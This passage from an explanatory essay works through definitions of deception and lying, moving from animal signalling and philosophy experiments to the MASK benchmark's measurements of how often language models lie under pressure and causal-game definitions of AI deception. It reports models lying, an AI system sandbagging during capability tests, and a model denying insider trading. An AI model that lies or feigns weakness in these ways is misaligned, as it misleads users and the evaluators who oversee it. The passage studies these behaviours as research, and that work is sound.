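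- Selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because of how receivers behave in X.

A male firefly approaches a predator's flash because approaching such flashes has led to mating, not because approaching predators has benefited males. The flash is therefore deceptive, even after males have adapted to the risk. The monkeys' shared alarm call for leopards and snakes is not deceptive, because looking out for both dangers has helped monkeys in both cases.

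These conditions also allow the receiver to benefit from the deception, and Birch gives a real example. Adult pied babblers, birds of the southern African savannah, make a "purr call" when feeding their young. By 14 days old, nestlings have learned to associate the call with food, and they beg more in response to it when hungry. After the young leave the nest, adults also make the call when they have no food, including in the minutes after a predator alarm. The fledglings come to the adult because the call has previously meant food, and this keeps them alive by moving them away from the predator.

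Birch calls this cooperative deception. It may also be altruistic when the caller isn't a parent, but nobody has shown that calling reduces the adult's reproductive success. He knows of no other convincing example and suspects that such cases are rare, because the adult has to know more than the fledgling about the danger and the best response to it. Young animals still learning what calls mean are one of the few groups in which other examples might be found.

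Birch also disagrees with Artiga and Paternotte about what the examples are for. Artiga and Paternotte want a definition that agrees with both common sense and science where possible. Birch treats "biological deception" as a technical term and gives little weight to ordinary intuitions. He objects to requiring that deception harm the receiver because biologists who used such a definition might never look for cases like the babblers. This is an argument from fruitfulness, of the kind Carnap recommended, and it would hold even if ordinary speakers wouldn't say that babblers deceive their young.

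Birch doesn't discuss fixed camouflage, because he is defining deceptive signals. If we extend his conditions to the moth anyway, we get the familiar problem that the perfect moth doesn't deceive. The bird moves on because doing so benefits it when a patch is bare. The imperfect moth's appearance raises the probability of a bare patch from 0.9 to 0.918, but the perfect moth's appearance leaves it at 0.9.

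### Deception as a kind of mimicry

Artiga and Paternotte responded to Birch's objection in 2023 by replacing "misinformation" with false representation. On their account, a deceptive trait is a partial copy of some model, and its function is to cause the same representation in the receiver that the model would, but falsely. For example, a stick insect causes a bird to represent a twig when there isn't one. This account classifies deception as a form of mimicry, which reverses the usual classification in biology.

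This account also treats a human lie as a partial copy, in this case of what an honest speaker would say, although the lie gets its function from the liar's intention instead of from natural selection. The original being copied doesn't have to exist. A liar can use a sentence that nobody has ever said honestly, just as a caterpillar can look like a snake without resembling any particular species.

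The monkeys' alarm call is no longer a problem if it represents "leopard or snake", because that content is true. But the same reasoning could undermine the verdict on the firefly, because if the flash represents "mate or predator", it is true even when a predator sends it. Artiga and Paternotte therefore need a theory of representation on which the flash means only "mate", but they don't choose among the several candidates.

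The revision also excludes some animals that the earlier account included. A pattern that breaks up a moth's outline no longer counts as deceptive because it doesn't copy anything, even if its function is to make birds misjudge the moth's shape. Under the revision, nothing can deceive bacteria if they don't represent anything.

| Account | Moth that birds usually miss | Moth that birds always miss | Firefly, after males adapt | One alarm call for two dangers |
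|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | Deceives | Doesn't | Deceives | Doesn't |
| Fallis and Lewis, original account | Deceives | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| Artiga and Paternotte, 2017 | Deceives | Deceives | Deceives | Depends on what misinformation is |
| Birch, extended to camouflage | Deceives | Doesn't | Deceives | Doesn't |
| Artiga and Paternotte, 2023 | Depends on the bird | Depends on the bird | Deceives | Doesn't |

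The accounts that classify the perfect moth as deceptive, at least sometimes, do so because of what its colouring is for. Accounts based on probabilities can't classify it as deceptive, because a disguise that always works doesn't change the probabilities.

### People who deceive without knowing it

If function can replace intention in defining deception by moths, it might do so for people as well. Krstić argues that human behaviour is deceptive when its function is to mislead and it succeeds. He distinguishes a behaviour's function from its result. A western hognose snake that meets a predator may play dead, rolling onto its back with its mouth open and its tongue hanging out. The function is to mislead the predator and the result is that the predator leaves, but the snake need not understand how the first leads to the second.

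Krstić also gives a human example. Some women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna, a poisonous plant, to dilate their pupils because they thought large pupils were beautiful. Citing modern studies, Krstić argues that large pupils look attractive because they give a false, subconscious impression of sexual interest. The women didn't know they were misleading anyone, so he concludes that they deceived people without intending to, much as the firefly does.

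Whether the belladonna example counts as deception depends on the history of the practice. Krstić holds that a behaviour gets its function from natural selection or a comparable process, which can be cultural. If women kept using belladonna because the false impression it created was effective, misleading people could have become the function of the practice. But the first woman to try it would have misled people without deceiving them, as would the first moth that looked like bark have misled its predators.

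In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) uses the functional account to explain self-deception too. Someone who fails at work may feel better after blaming his boss. If the function of the blame is to mislead himself, he deceives himself, even if he finds the explanation reasonable. The account avoids the paradox of a person knowingly carrying out a plan to fool himself.

One objection is that the account leaves out what makes deceivers blameworthy. *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception* (Wehofsits, 2023) separates intentional deception from unintentional misleading, partly because people bear different responsibility for them. A woman who used belladonna without knowing why it worked seems no more to blame for the false impression than someone with naturally large pupils, yet the account classes her as a deceiver, along with swindlers.

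One reply uses Krstić's distinction between function and result. In his example, a swindler who lies about an investment intends both to get the victim's money and to get it by misleading the victim. The woman using belladonna intends only to look attractive. We can therefore blame the swindler for intending to mislead, while still saying that both of them deceive. The drawback is that "you deceived me" would no longer be an accusation unless the speaker added "and you meant to".

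## Lies and honest mistakes

People who accuse a speaker of lying make a claim about what the speaker believed. Suppose Ana tells a traveller that the last bus leaves at ten, when it leaves at nine, and the traveller misses it. Her words and their result are the same whether she lied or not. She made an honest mistake if she thought the bus left at ten, but she lied if she knew it left at nine and wanted the traveller to miss it.

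| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker believes it is true** | Telling the truth | Honest mistake |
| **The speaker believes it is false** | Disputed | Ordinary lie |

Almost any definition of lying correctly classifies telling the truth and the ordinary lie, so the useful tests are the honest mistake and the disputed case, in which someone says something true while believing it false. Defining a lie as a false statement fails on the honest mistake, which is clearly not a lie. The disputed case separates definitions that require a lie to be false from those that require only that the speaker believe it false.

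People disagree about whether a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. The usual example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, but he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be hiding there, and the guards arrest him.

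### The traditional definitions

The most widely accepted definition of lying, which James Mahon sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has four conditions: the speaker must make a statement, believe it is false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. The second condition excludes honest mistakes. None of the conditions requires the statement to be false, so Ibbieta lied even though what he said turned out to be true.

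Ibbieta didn't deceive the guards about Gris, though, because deceiving requires causing a false belief and they ended up with a true one.

The traditional definition of deceiving needs two separate clauses to excuse innocent speakers. Mahon imagines that Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. She intends him to believe this false claim, so the definition excuses her only because she believes it too. In another version, Steffi correctly tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi would have recognised Paul's belief as false if she had known about it, but she is innocent because she didn't intend to cause it.

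### Cases that press each clause

Philosophers have challenged every condition in the definition of lying. The first condition is that the liar makes a statement, so someone who wears a wedding ring to seem married isn't lying. Asking a question isn't making a statement either, but Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) found in *Can a Question Be a Lie?* that ordinary speakers judge some insincere questions to be lies. These questions presuppose something that the speaker believes is false and wants to convey. A car dealer might ask, "Did you know this car has had only one owner?" when the dealer knows it has had three.

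Misleading truths challenge the second condition. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she saw him last night. Mary doesn't lie by the traditional definition, although she deceives John if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino. *How the truth can make a great lie* uses three experiments to argue that people's concept of lying covers what a speaker implies, and so would include Mary's answer.

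The second condition also excludes speakers who have no belief either way. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. He neither lied nor deceived her by the traditional definitions, because he didn't believe the bridge was unsafe. The philosopher Thomas Carson offers a weaker clause for deception, which requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true. Under this clause, Michael deceived Gertrude, but Steffi still didn't deceive Paul about the Friday talk, because she believed what she told him. Her honest mistake therefore can't be used to choose between the two clauses.

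The third condition has odd results when the target is an eavesdropper. If Mickey thinks the FBI is tapping his phone and gives Danny a false pick-up time to fool the agents, he isn't lying to them, because he isn't addressing them.

The most important objection concerns the intention to deceive. In one of Carson's examples, a dean punishes students for cheating only if they confess. A guilty student tells the dean that he didn't cheat, without caring whether the dean believes him. This looks like a "bald-faced" lie, but the student doesn't intend to deceive anybody. Carson therefore drops the intention to deceive from the definition and instead requires the speaker to guarantee that the statement is true, as people implicitly do in ordinary conversation. Mahon replies that it is hard to see how the student could guarantee a statement to the dean if he believes the dean already knows it is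 false.

The bald-faced lie may not be a counterexample to the traditional definition of lying. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, summarises experiments in which most people called such statements lies but also thought that the speaker intended to deceive. Given that intention, the traditional definition also counts the statements as lies.

### Eight stories

The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed in 1981 that the word "lie" has no strict conditions. A typical lie is false, and the speaker believes it is false and intends to deceive. A statement with only some of these features is a lie to some degree. Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories, one for each combination of present and absent features. Participants said whether the character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree. Coleman and Kay combined these answers into a score from 1 (definitely not a lie) to 7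 (definitely a lie).

hellog (2016), a blog on the history of English, quotes their conclusion that the speaker's belief mattered most, then the intention to deceive, and then actual falsity. One of the stories is close to Ibbieta's. Katerina tells her mother that she is sick, to get out of an arithmetic test, and then turns out to have measles. According to Kneer, 70% of participants said that she had lied.

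In *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, Adha (2020) gave adapted versions of the stories to 120 Indonesian speakers and excluded 18 who misjudged the obvious lie or the obvious truth.

| Story | False? | Believed false? | Meant to deceive? | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who ate a cake denies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.89 |
| A guest praises a dull dinner out of politeness | Yes | Yes | No | 5.25 |
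| A boy off to play video games says he is going by the cookie shop, not knowing it has moved | Yes | No | Yes | 5.05 |
| A nurse mixes up two charts and names the wrong operation | Yes | No | No | 4.59 |
| A girl says she is sick to avoid a test, and is | No | Yes | Yes | 3.27 |
| A woman dodges a question about her ex-boyfriend with a true remark | No | No | Yes | 3.22 |
| A man with football tickets calls in sick, and is | No | Yes | No | 1.63 |
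| A chess player truthfully says who moved a piece | No | No | No | 1.24 |

The four stories with a false statement average 5.4 and the four with a true one average 2.3, a difference of 3.1 points. The corresponding difference is 1.4 points for the intention to deceive and only 0.7 for the speaker's belief, a very different order from Coleman and Kay's. The nurse made an honest mistake, yet her score of 4.59 is on the "lie" side of the scale. But American, Arab and Hungarian participants in other studies gave her between 1.94 and 2.97.

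This may not show that the honest mistake is a clear case only in some languages, because two of the stories meant to isolate the effect of belief may have failed to do so. One of the respondents Adha quotes said that the nurse had pretended to know the answer, and someone who pretends to know isn't honestly mistaken. In the football story, the man woke up with a slight stomach ache, so a reader could easily think that he believed he was sick. The Indonesian word in the questionnaire, *bohong*, may also be broader than "lie".

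### Must a lie be false?

Ibbieta lied according to the traditional definition, and most philosophers agree. Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying*, tested whether other people do too. In their first experiment, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is, and Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house. In one version he tries to protect her by saying she is at the grocery store, which happens to be true. In the other he honestly says she is at her brother's house, which is false. The experiment had 170 participants. Of those who read the first version, 78% judged that he had lied or not told the truth, compared with 8% of those who read the second.

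These results fit the traditional definition, but Turri and Turri suspected that people were answering from Jacob's point of view, or saying that he lied just to express disapproval. They therefore gave 167 new participants four options to choose from and covered all four cells of the table.

| What Jacob says | Most popular description | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and true | Tried to tell the truth and succeeded | 95% |
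| Honest but false | Tried to tell the truth but failed | 88% |
| Dishonest but true | Tried to tell a lie but failed | 88% |
| Dishonest and false | Tried to tell a lie and succeeded | 95% |

In a third experiment, 80 people chose between saying that Jacob "actually did lie" and that he "only thinks he lied". When his dishonest statement was false, 90% said he actually lied, but only 10% did when it was true. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie must be false.

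Alex Wiegmann and colleagues replied in 2016 that the options were confusing. By the traditional definition, Jacob lied to the agents simply by saying what he believed to be false, so he couldn't have tried to lie and failed. People who think of lying that way might have taken "failed" to mean that he failed to say something false. When Wiegmann and colleagues added to each option that Jacob's statement turned out to be true, 72% in one experiment and 81% in the other said that he had lied. They also described someone who makes a promise and then fails to keep it. Most participants chose the option that he "tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise", although he had made one.

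Turri and Turri tried again in 2021 with a story about Karen, who thinks her children swam in a neighbour's pool but tells him that they didn't. She is wrong, so what she tells him is true. About three quarters of participants chose "Karen thinks she lied but did not actually lie". Wiegmann later repeated the question and then asked people whether their answer meant that Karen had lied. Of the 266 who had chosen the same option, 58% said it did. In a separate experiment, he asked only whether Karen lied, and about 73% said yes, whether or not he had told them to answer from their own perspective.

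Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021) nonetheless call falsity essential to lying, and mention the hypothesis that to lie is to assert something one knows is false. Ibbieta's statement was true, so he couldn't have known it was false, and on this hypothesis he didn't lie. Their citations include a 1990 experiment by Strichartz and Burton, which Kneer cites for the opposite view. Both sides can use it because the youngest children in the experiment judged only by whether the statement was true, while adults judged mainly by what the speaker believed.

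Wiegmann's experiments explain the conflicting results well and suggest that most English-speaking adults don't think a lie has to be false. But about a quarter disagree, even when the question is simple. The accidentally true statement is therefore a borderline case that a definition could reasonably classify either way. The honest mistake is much clearer, at least in English, since only 8% judged Jacob a liar for making one.

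### Can a robot lie?

Kneer asked whether people apply the same concept to machines. He recruited 399 Americans and analysed the answers of 333. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her, so he tells a guest that she isn't in the hotel. In half the stories she has just gone out, so Ken's statement is true.

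When the statement was false, 92% said that the human had lied, and 92% said the same of the robot. When it was true, the figures were 75% for the human and 64% for the robot, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 20% thought that Ken had deceived the guest when his statement was true, although most still thought that he had lied. This matches how the traditional definitions classify Ibbieta. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

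The experiment shows that people will call a robot a liar once they accept that it thinks one thing and says another. It doesn't show when they should accept this, because the story included Ken's thoughts. Researchers who test a real system have to find out what it thinks.

### Testing language models for lies

Some tests of "honesty" in language models only check whether the answers are true. Honest mistakes lower a model's score on such a test, and a model that knows more will score higher even if it is just as willing to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to separate lies from honest mistakes by finding out what a model believes before judging what it says. Other researchers look for lies in a model's written reasoning, but this doesn't work when a company hides the reasoning.

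MASK has 1,500 examples. In each, a "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation that the facts would embarrass. The model also answers neutral questions about the same fact. A second language model works out what each response implies about the fact, and a program compares the results.

One example concerns whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. It was 11.4%, so MASK would classify the possible answers as follows:

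| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Is the model lying? | Is its belief accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | No | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No |

The third row is an honest mistake. In the last row, the model says something true that contradicts its neutral answer. MASK counts this as a lie, just as the traditional definition counts Ibbieta's statement as a lie.

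Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. The table gives the results for four of these models, as percentages of all examples. "Neither" means the model avoided the question or had no consistent belief. The column after it excludes those examples.

| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | Lies, leaving out "neither" | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 82 | 72.5 |
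| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 67 | 78.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 36 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 49 | 23.0 |

The benchmark's honesty score is the percentage of examples on which a model doesn't lie. A model with no belief to contradict isn't counted as lying, so Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scores 86.9, higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Llama answered honestly only 13.9% of the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores (−0.60). Leaving out the examples on which a model had no belief weakens the negative correlation but doesn't reverse it.

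Testing a model only once on each prompt can also understate how often it lies. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63% of the examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 42%. Instructing a model to be honest helped somewhat, raising Llama 2 7B's score by about 12 points. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which is about making models more honest by changing their internal activity, also uses MASK.

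Ren and colleagues include the intention to deceive in their definition of lying, as the traditional definition does, but their benchmark doesn't measure it. Instead, they choose scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone. This is reasonable when the model is talking to a customer, but less clearly so when a user asks it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. The user may know that the draft is false, and the people it would mislead aren't the ones the model is addressing. Whether the model is lying then depends on disputes about ghostwriters and eavesdroppers that the benchmark doesn't settle.

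A model that makes up a statistic without any view about the real figure is like Michael in the bridge case. MASK doesn't count this as a lie, but Carson's weaker clause would count it as deception if the figure was false and someone believed it. MASK also ignores misleading omissions, which people may care about more than lies, at least with robots. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes an experiment with 498 participants, who rated a robot that concealed one of its capacities as more deceptive than one that lied.

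### Is the elicited answer a belief?

Ren and colleagues say that a model believes whatever it answers when it isn't under pressure to lie, as long as its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer. They ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. For instance, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should give directions to Paris when asked the way to the French capital. Larger models pass these checks more often, which they take as evidence that models have beliefs worth studying. McCarthy, who was willing to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, would presumably have agreed, though Searle would not have.

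Even if models have beliefs, the neutral answer might not reveal them. A spy who has used the same cover story for years will also give consistent answers to related questions. If a model had learned to give a false stock answer to the neutral question and told the truth only under pressure, MASK would record the truthful answer as a lie. If the pressure prompt instead persuaded the model of something false, its answer would be an honest mistake, but MASK would again record a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out prompts that claim to offer new evidence.

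The model may also be playing different roles when it gives the two answers, since the neutral prompt casts it as a helpful assistant and the pressure prompt may cast it as a company's spokesperson. To check whether the model knew that it was lying, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o to step out of its role and say whether its earlier answer was true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time, excluding cases where it had been evasive. This is good evidence that the contradictions are not just errors by the model that reads the answers. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o knew its answer was false when it gave it, because it could have noticed only on rereading.

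The evidence of a lie would be stronger if a model acted on its neutral answer while saying the opposite. Suppose an AI system that manages deliveries tells the public that a bridge is safe but sends its own vans on a longer route to avoid it. If we define belief by how a system behaves, the detour is evidence that the system believes the bridge is dangerous, despite what it says.

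## A causal definition of deception applied to the cases

If a system's behaviour is evidence of its beliefs, as with the vans that avoid the bridge, it may be possible to define deception by behaviour alone. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates a definition of this kind, from earlier work by Ward and others, that is exact enough for a program to check. Many researchers in the area don't use a formal definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which contained none.

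### Belief, intention and deception

The definition applies to causal games. These are causal models in which some variables are agents' decisions and others are the agents' utilities.

- **Belief:** an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.
- **Intention:** an agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative.
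- **Deception:** S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it.

An agent intends an outcome if, when that outcome is guaranteed whatever the agent does, it would be just as happy to act differently. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He knows the car will burn but doesn't intend to destroy it, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

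### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game between a signaller S and a target T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows its own strength, but T doesn't. S either defends or retreats, and T sees which and then either attacks or holds back. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or holding back against a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 if T holds back, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

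| | S's utility if T holds back | S's utility if T attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong S defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong S retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak S defends | 2 | 0 |
| Weak S retreats | 3 | 1 |

Suppose S always defends. T then learns nothing from seeing S defend, so T expects 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking, and holds back. If S retreated, T would attack. A weak S therefore gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating honestly, while a strong S gets 3 by defending and 0 by retreating. Neither side can do better by changing its policy alone.

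When S is weak, T falsely believes that S is strong. T holds back, as it would if it had observed that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak.

S also intends T to hold back, since S bluffs only to prevent an attack. Always defending earns S an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, while the honest policy of retreating when weak earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If T were certain to hold back, the honest policy would earn 3.0, and S would prefer it.

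The remaining condition is that S doesn't believe what T believes, namely that S is strong. The paper reads "S does not believe that X = weak", where X is S's strength, but "weak" should be "strong". The condition is correct in the paper's checking procedure.

So a weak S deceives T, as most people would expect of a bluff. Skyrms's account doesn't classify this as deception, because S defends whether strong or weak, so defending carries no information about S's strength. Similarly, the appearance of a perfectly camouflaged moth carries no information about whether the moth is there. The causal definition avoids this problem because it depends on what T does, not on how T's probabilities change.

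The disadvantage is that T's beliefs then depend on the payoffs. T knows that one S in ten is weak, and holds back because that has the higher expected payoff. If beating a weak S were worth 10 instead of 1, T would expect a payoff of 1.0 from attacking an S that always defends, and would attack. T would then count as believing that S is weak, although it still assigned probability 0.9 to S being strong.

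### What the bluffer believes

The slip is easy to miss because the sentence is true as printed. An S that always defends would defend whether it observed that it was strong or weak, so it fails the second half of the test for belief in both cases. By this definition, S has no belief about its strength, even though it observes its strength at the start of every game.

This is a strange description of a bluffer, but it doesn't affect the verdict, because the definition of deception uses Carson's weaker clause, which requires only that S not believe the falsehood. The traditional clause in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires the deceiver to know or believe that the claim is false. Combined with this test for belief, that clause would wrongly imply that S doesn't deceive T in an ordinary bluff. Anyone who defines belief this way therefore has a reason to adopt Carson's clause, whatever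 they think of Michael and the bridge.

The difficulty arises for only some deceivers. In another of Sahbane and colleagues' games, S sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and reports a number to T, who bets on what S saw. S usually gains when T bets correctly. One time in ten, S gains more if T bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2), so S reports that number instead. T still does best by trusting the report. S's report always depends on the number it sees, so S has definite beliefs about the number.

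We can add honest mistakes to this game by letting S sometimes misread the number. Suppose the number is really 0:

| Number S sees | Does S gain more by misleading T? | S's report | Does S deceive T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | No, since T's belief is true |
| 0 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | No | 1 | No, since S believes its report |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | No, since T's belief is true |

These are the expected verdicts. The third row is an honest mistake, and in the last row S tries to mislead T but accidentally tells the truth, as Ibbieta did with the guards.

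### A weak S that thinks it is strong

In the war game, honest mistakes are harder to handle. S can't be wrong about its strength in the original version, so suppose it relies on scouts. In 90 of 100 games, S is strong, and the scouts always report this correctly. In the other 10, S is weak, and the scouts report this correctly eight times but say "strong" twice. Always defending is still S's best policy.

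In the two games where the scouts are wrong, S sincerely thinks it is strong and defends. T falsely believes that S is strong. S would have defended whatever the scouts had said, so by the definition it has no belief about its strength. S also intends T to hold back, because always defending earns it more on average (2.90) than following its scouts (2.82), but following them would earn it 2.98 if T were certain to hold back. S therefore meets all three conditions and counts as deceiving T, as it does in the eight games where it knows it is weak.

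This is a false positive. If Ana sincerely tells the traveller that the last bus leaves at ten, she hasn't deceived him, even if she would have said the same had she known it left at nine. Similarly, this S is not very honest, since it would have bluffed if the scouts had told it the truth, but it hasn't deceived T. The problem doesn't arise for an S that always follows its scouts. That S defends because they say "strong" and would have retreated if they had said "weak", so it believes that it is strong and doesn't deceive T.

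One repair is to require that S have the intention on the particular occasion, as Ward and colleagues do in their fuller definition of intention. In their example, a spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal doesn't arrive and a submarine enters a minefield by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause that, because it would have happened anyway. Their definition keeps only the smallest set of occasions on which guaranteeing the outcome would make the alternative as good as the agent's choice. For S, these are the eight games in which it knows it is weak. Guaranteeing that T holds back in those games alone raises the value of following the scouts to 2.98. In the other two games, S would have defended anyway if it had followed its scouts, and T would have held back. S therefore deceives T eight times, not ten.

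Sahbane and colleagues' version may already include this requirement, since their procedure checks one setting of the game at a time, but their verbal definition doesn't tie the intention to a setting. The repair also leaves S without a belief about its own strength. It classifies S as not deceptive because an honest S would have done the same, not because S was sincere.

A more direct repair is to test S's belief where bluffing is pointless. Suppose T can see how strong S is, and S knows this. T will attack a weak S whatever S does, so a weak S gets 0 for defending and 1 for retreating. An S that knows it is weak will retreat, while a weak S whose scouts wrongly reported that it is strong will still defend. If we use this behaviour to decide what S believes in the original game, the bluffer believes it is weak and the mistaken S believes it is strong. The MASK benchmark similarly uses a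 neutral question to find out what a model believes.

Experimenters can also test whether S is trying to mislead T by changing what T knows. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, separates a preference for false answers from a preference that depends on the advantage of misleading someone. Suppose a model has traded shares on inside information and will lose its gains if it admits this. It might prefer to deny the trade because denial lets it keep the gains, or because it tends to give false answers. Shkolnikov therefore compares this with a case in which the model didn't trade and would gain nothing by falsely admitting that it did. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a misleading answer.

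Such tests can go wrong if the experimenter changes more than intended. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken at face value, the test for intention implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive. Or the sentence may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling S that T can see its strength could have similar side effects.

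A modeller who already knows what S believes can avoid these experiments by writing the belief into the game. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends causal games so that each agent has its own, possibly wrong, model of the game. In the paper's example, an AI system thinks a human is testing its capabilities and can't see them, so it pretends to be less capable than it is. In fact, the human can see its capabilities and is testing its honesty, so the human doesn't deploy it. The system tries to deceive the human but fails, because the human forms no false belief. We could likewise give the bluffing S a model in which it is weak and the mistaken S a model in which it is strong.

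This makes the distinction clear but doesn't help anyone discover which S they are dealing with, which is the usual problem with real systems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that whether a behaviour is strategic deception depends on the deceiver's beliefs, and that research on animals faces the same difficulty. Testing S where bluffing is pointless is the most useful repair for telling which S it is, despite the risk of side effects.

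Removing intention from the definition would make the problem worse. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses a functional definition, in which an AI system deceives if its signals cause false beliefs and the receiver's resulting actions benefit the system. Under this definition, the mistaken S would be a deceiver even if it had always followed its scouts.

The false positive matters less for training agents that don't deceive, which was Sahbane and colleagues' goal. They used the definition as a shield, a check that rejects any deceptive policy during training. The shield would reject "always defend" because of the eight deliberate bluffs, regardless of how it classified the two mistakes. They also tested removing S's influence on T during training. Both methods produced an honest S in the war game, but in the number game S could gain only by influencing T, so it learned nothing when that influence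 was removed. The false positive would matter more to someone deciding whether to blame S for what it did in a particular game.

### The moth and the process that made it

Under the causal definition, a bird that overlooks a camouflaged moth has a false belief. The bird moves on, as it would if it had observed bare bark, and it would have pecked if it had observed a moth. This is true whether the bird is searching the trunk or just flying past, so the definition doesn't include the distinction between hiding and deceiving in Artiga and Paternotte's 2023 account. The moth doesn't believe that the bark is bare, since its behavior doesn't depend on whether the bark is bare.

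Whether the moth deceives the bird therefore depends on whether anything intentionally causes the bird to move on. Sahbane and colleagues define belief and intention for agents in Kenton and colleagues' sense, which requires counterfactual adaptation. Shkolnikov's example of a machine that flips two coins shows why a requirement like this is useful. One coin decides whether the machine trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits this. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and denies it, but the coins would land the same way if lying had no effect. Likewise, the moth would still look like bark if someone made certain that no bird would ever notice it, so the moth alone doesn't deceive anyone.

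The verdict changes if we include evolution. Suppose bark-coloured moths leave more offspring than pale ones because birds eat more of the pale ones, but the pigment is otherwise a disadvantage, so pale moths would leave more offspring if there were no birds. If someone permanently netted the trees to keep birds out, the population would gradually turn pale. By the test for intention, the population is bark-coloured in order to make birds move on. It has no belief that the patch is bare, so it deceives the birds, even if the camouflage is perfect.

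The nets would have to stay up for many generations. An experimenter who removed them after one summer would see almost no change in colour and might conclude that there was no agent.

If the pigment had no drawbacks, two versions of the test for intention would give different results. Ward and colleagues' main definition requires that the alternative be at least as good once the outcome is certain. Under the nets, being pale would be just as good as being bark-coloured, so the population would still pass. Their behavioural version requires that the policy actually change, and selection wouldn't favour a change. They prove that the two versions agree for agents that always choose the best policy and depart from the alternative only when they gain by it, but evolution doesn't reliably meet either condition.

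Someone who denies that evolution is an agent, perhaps because it has no foresight, must also deny that it deceives birds by this definition. The same question arises for other deceivers that can't adapt by themselves:

| Deceiver | What adapts | Does it deceive by itself? | Does it deceive together with what made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged moth | The population, by selection | No | Yes |
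| *Photuris* female with a fixed response | The population, by selection | No | Yes |
| Dog that limps for attention | The dog, by learning | Yes | Yes |
| Human liar | The liar | Yes | Yes |
| S in the war game, after training | The training process | No | Yes |

The dog counts as a deceiver by itself because it would learn to stop limping if it got attention anyway. The *Photuris* female would keep answering males' flashes even if the males were certain to approach anyway, so her case is like the moth's. Of Mitchell's four levels, the definition covers levels 3 and 4 without including evolution, but covers levels 1 and 2 only if we include it.

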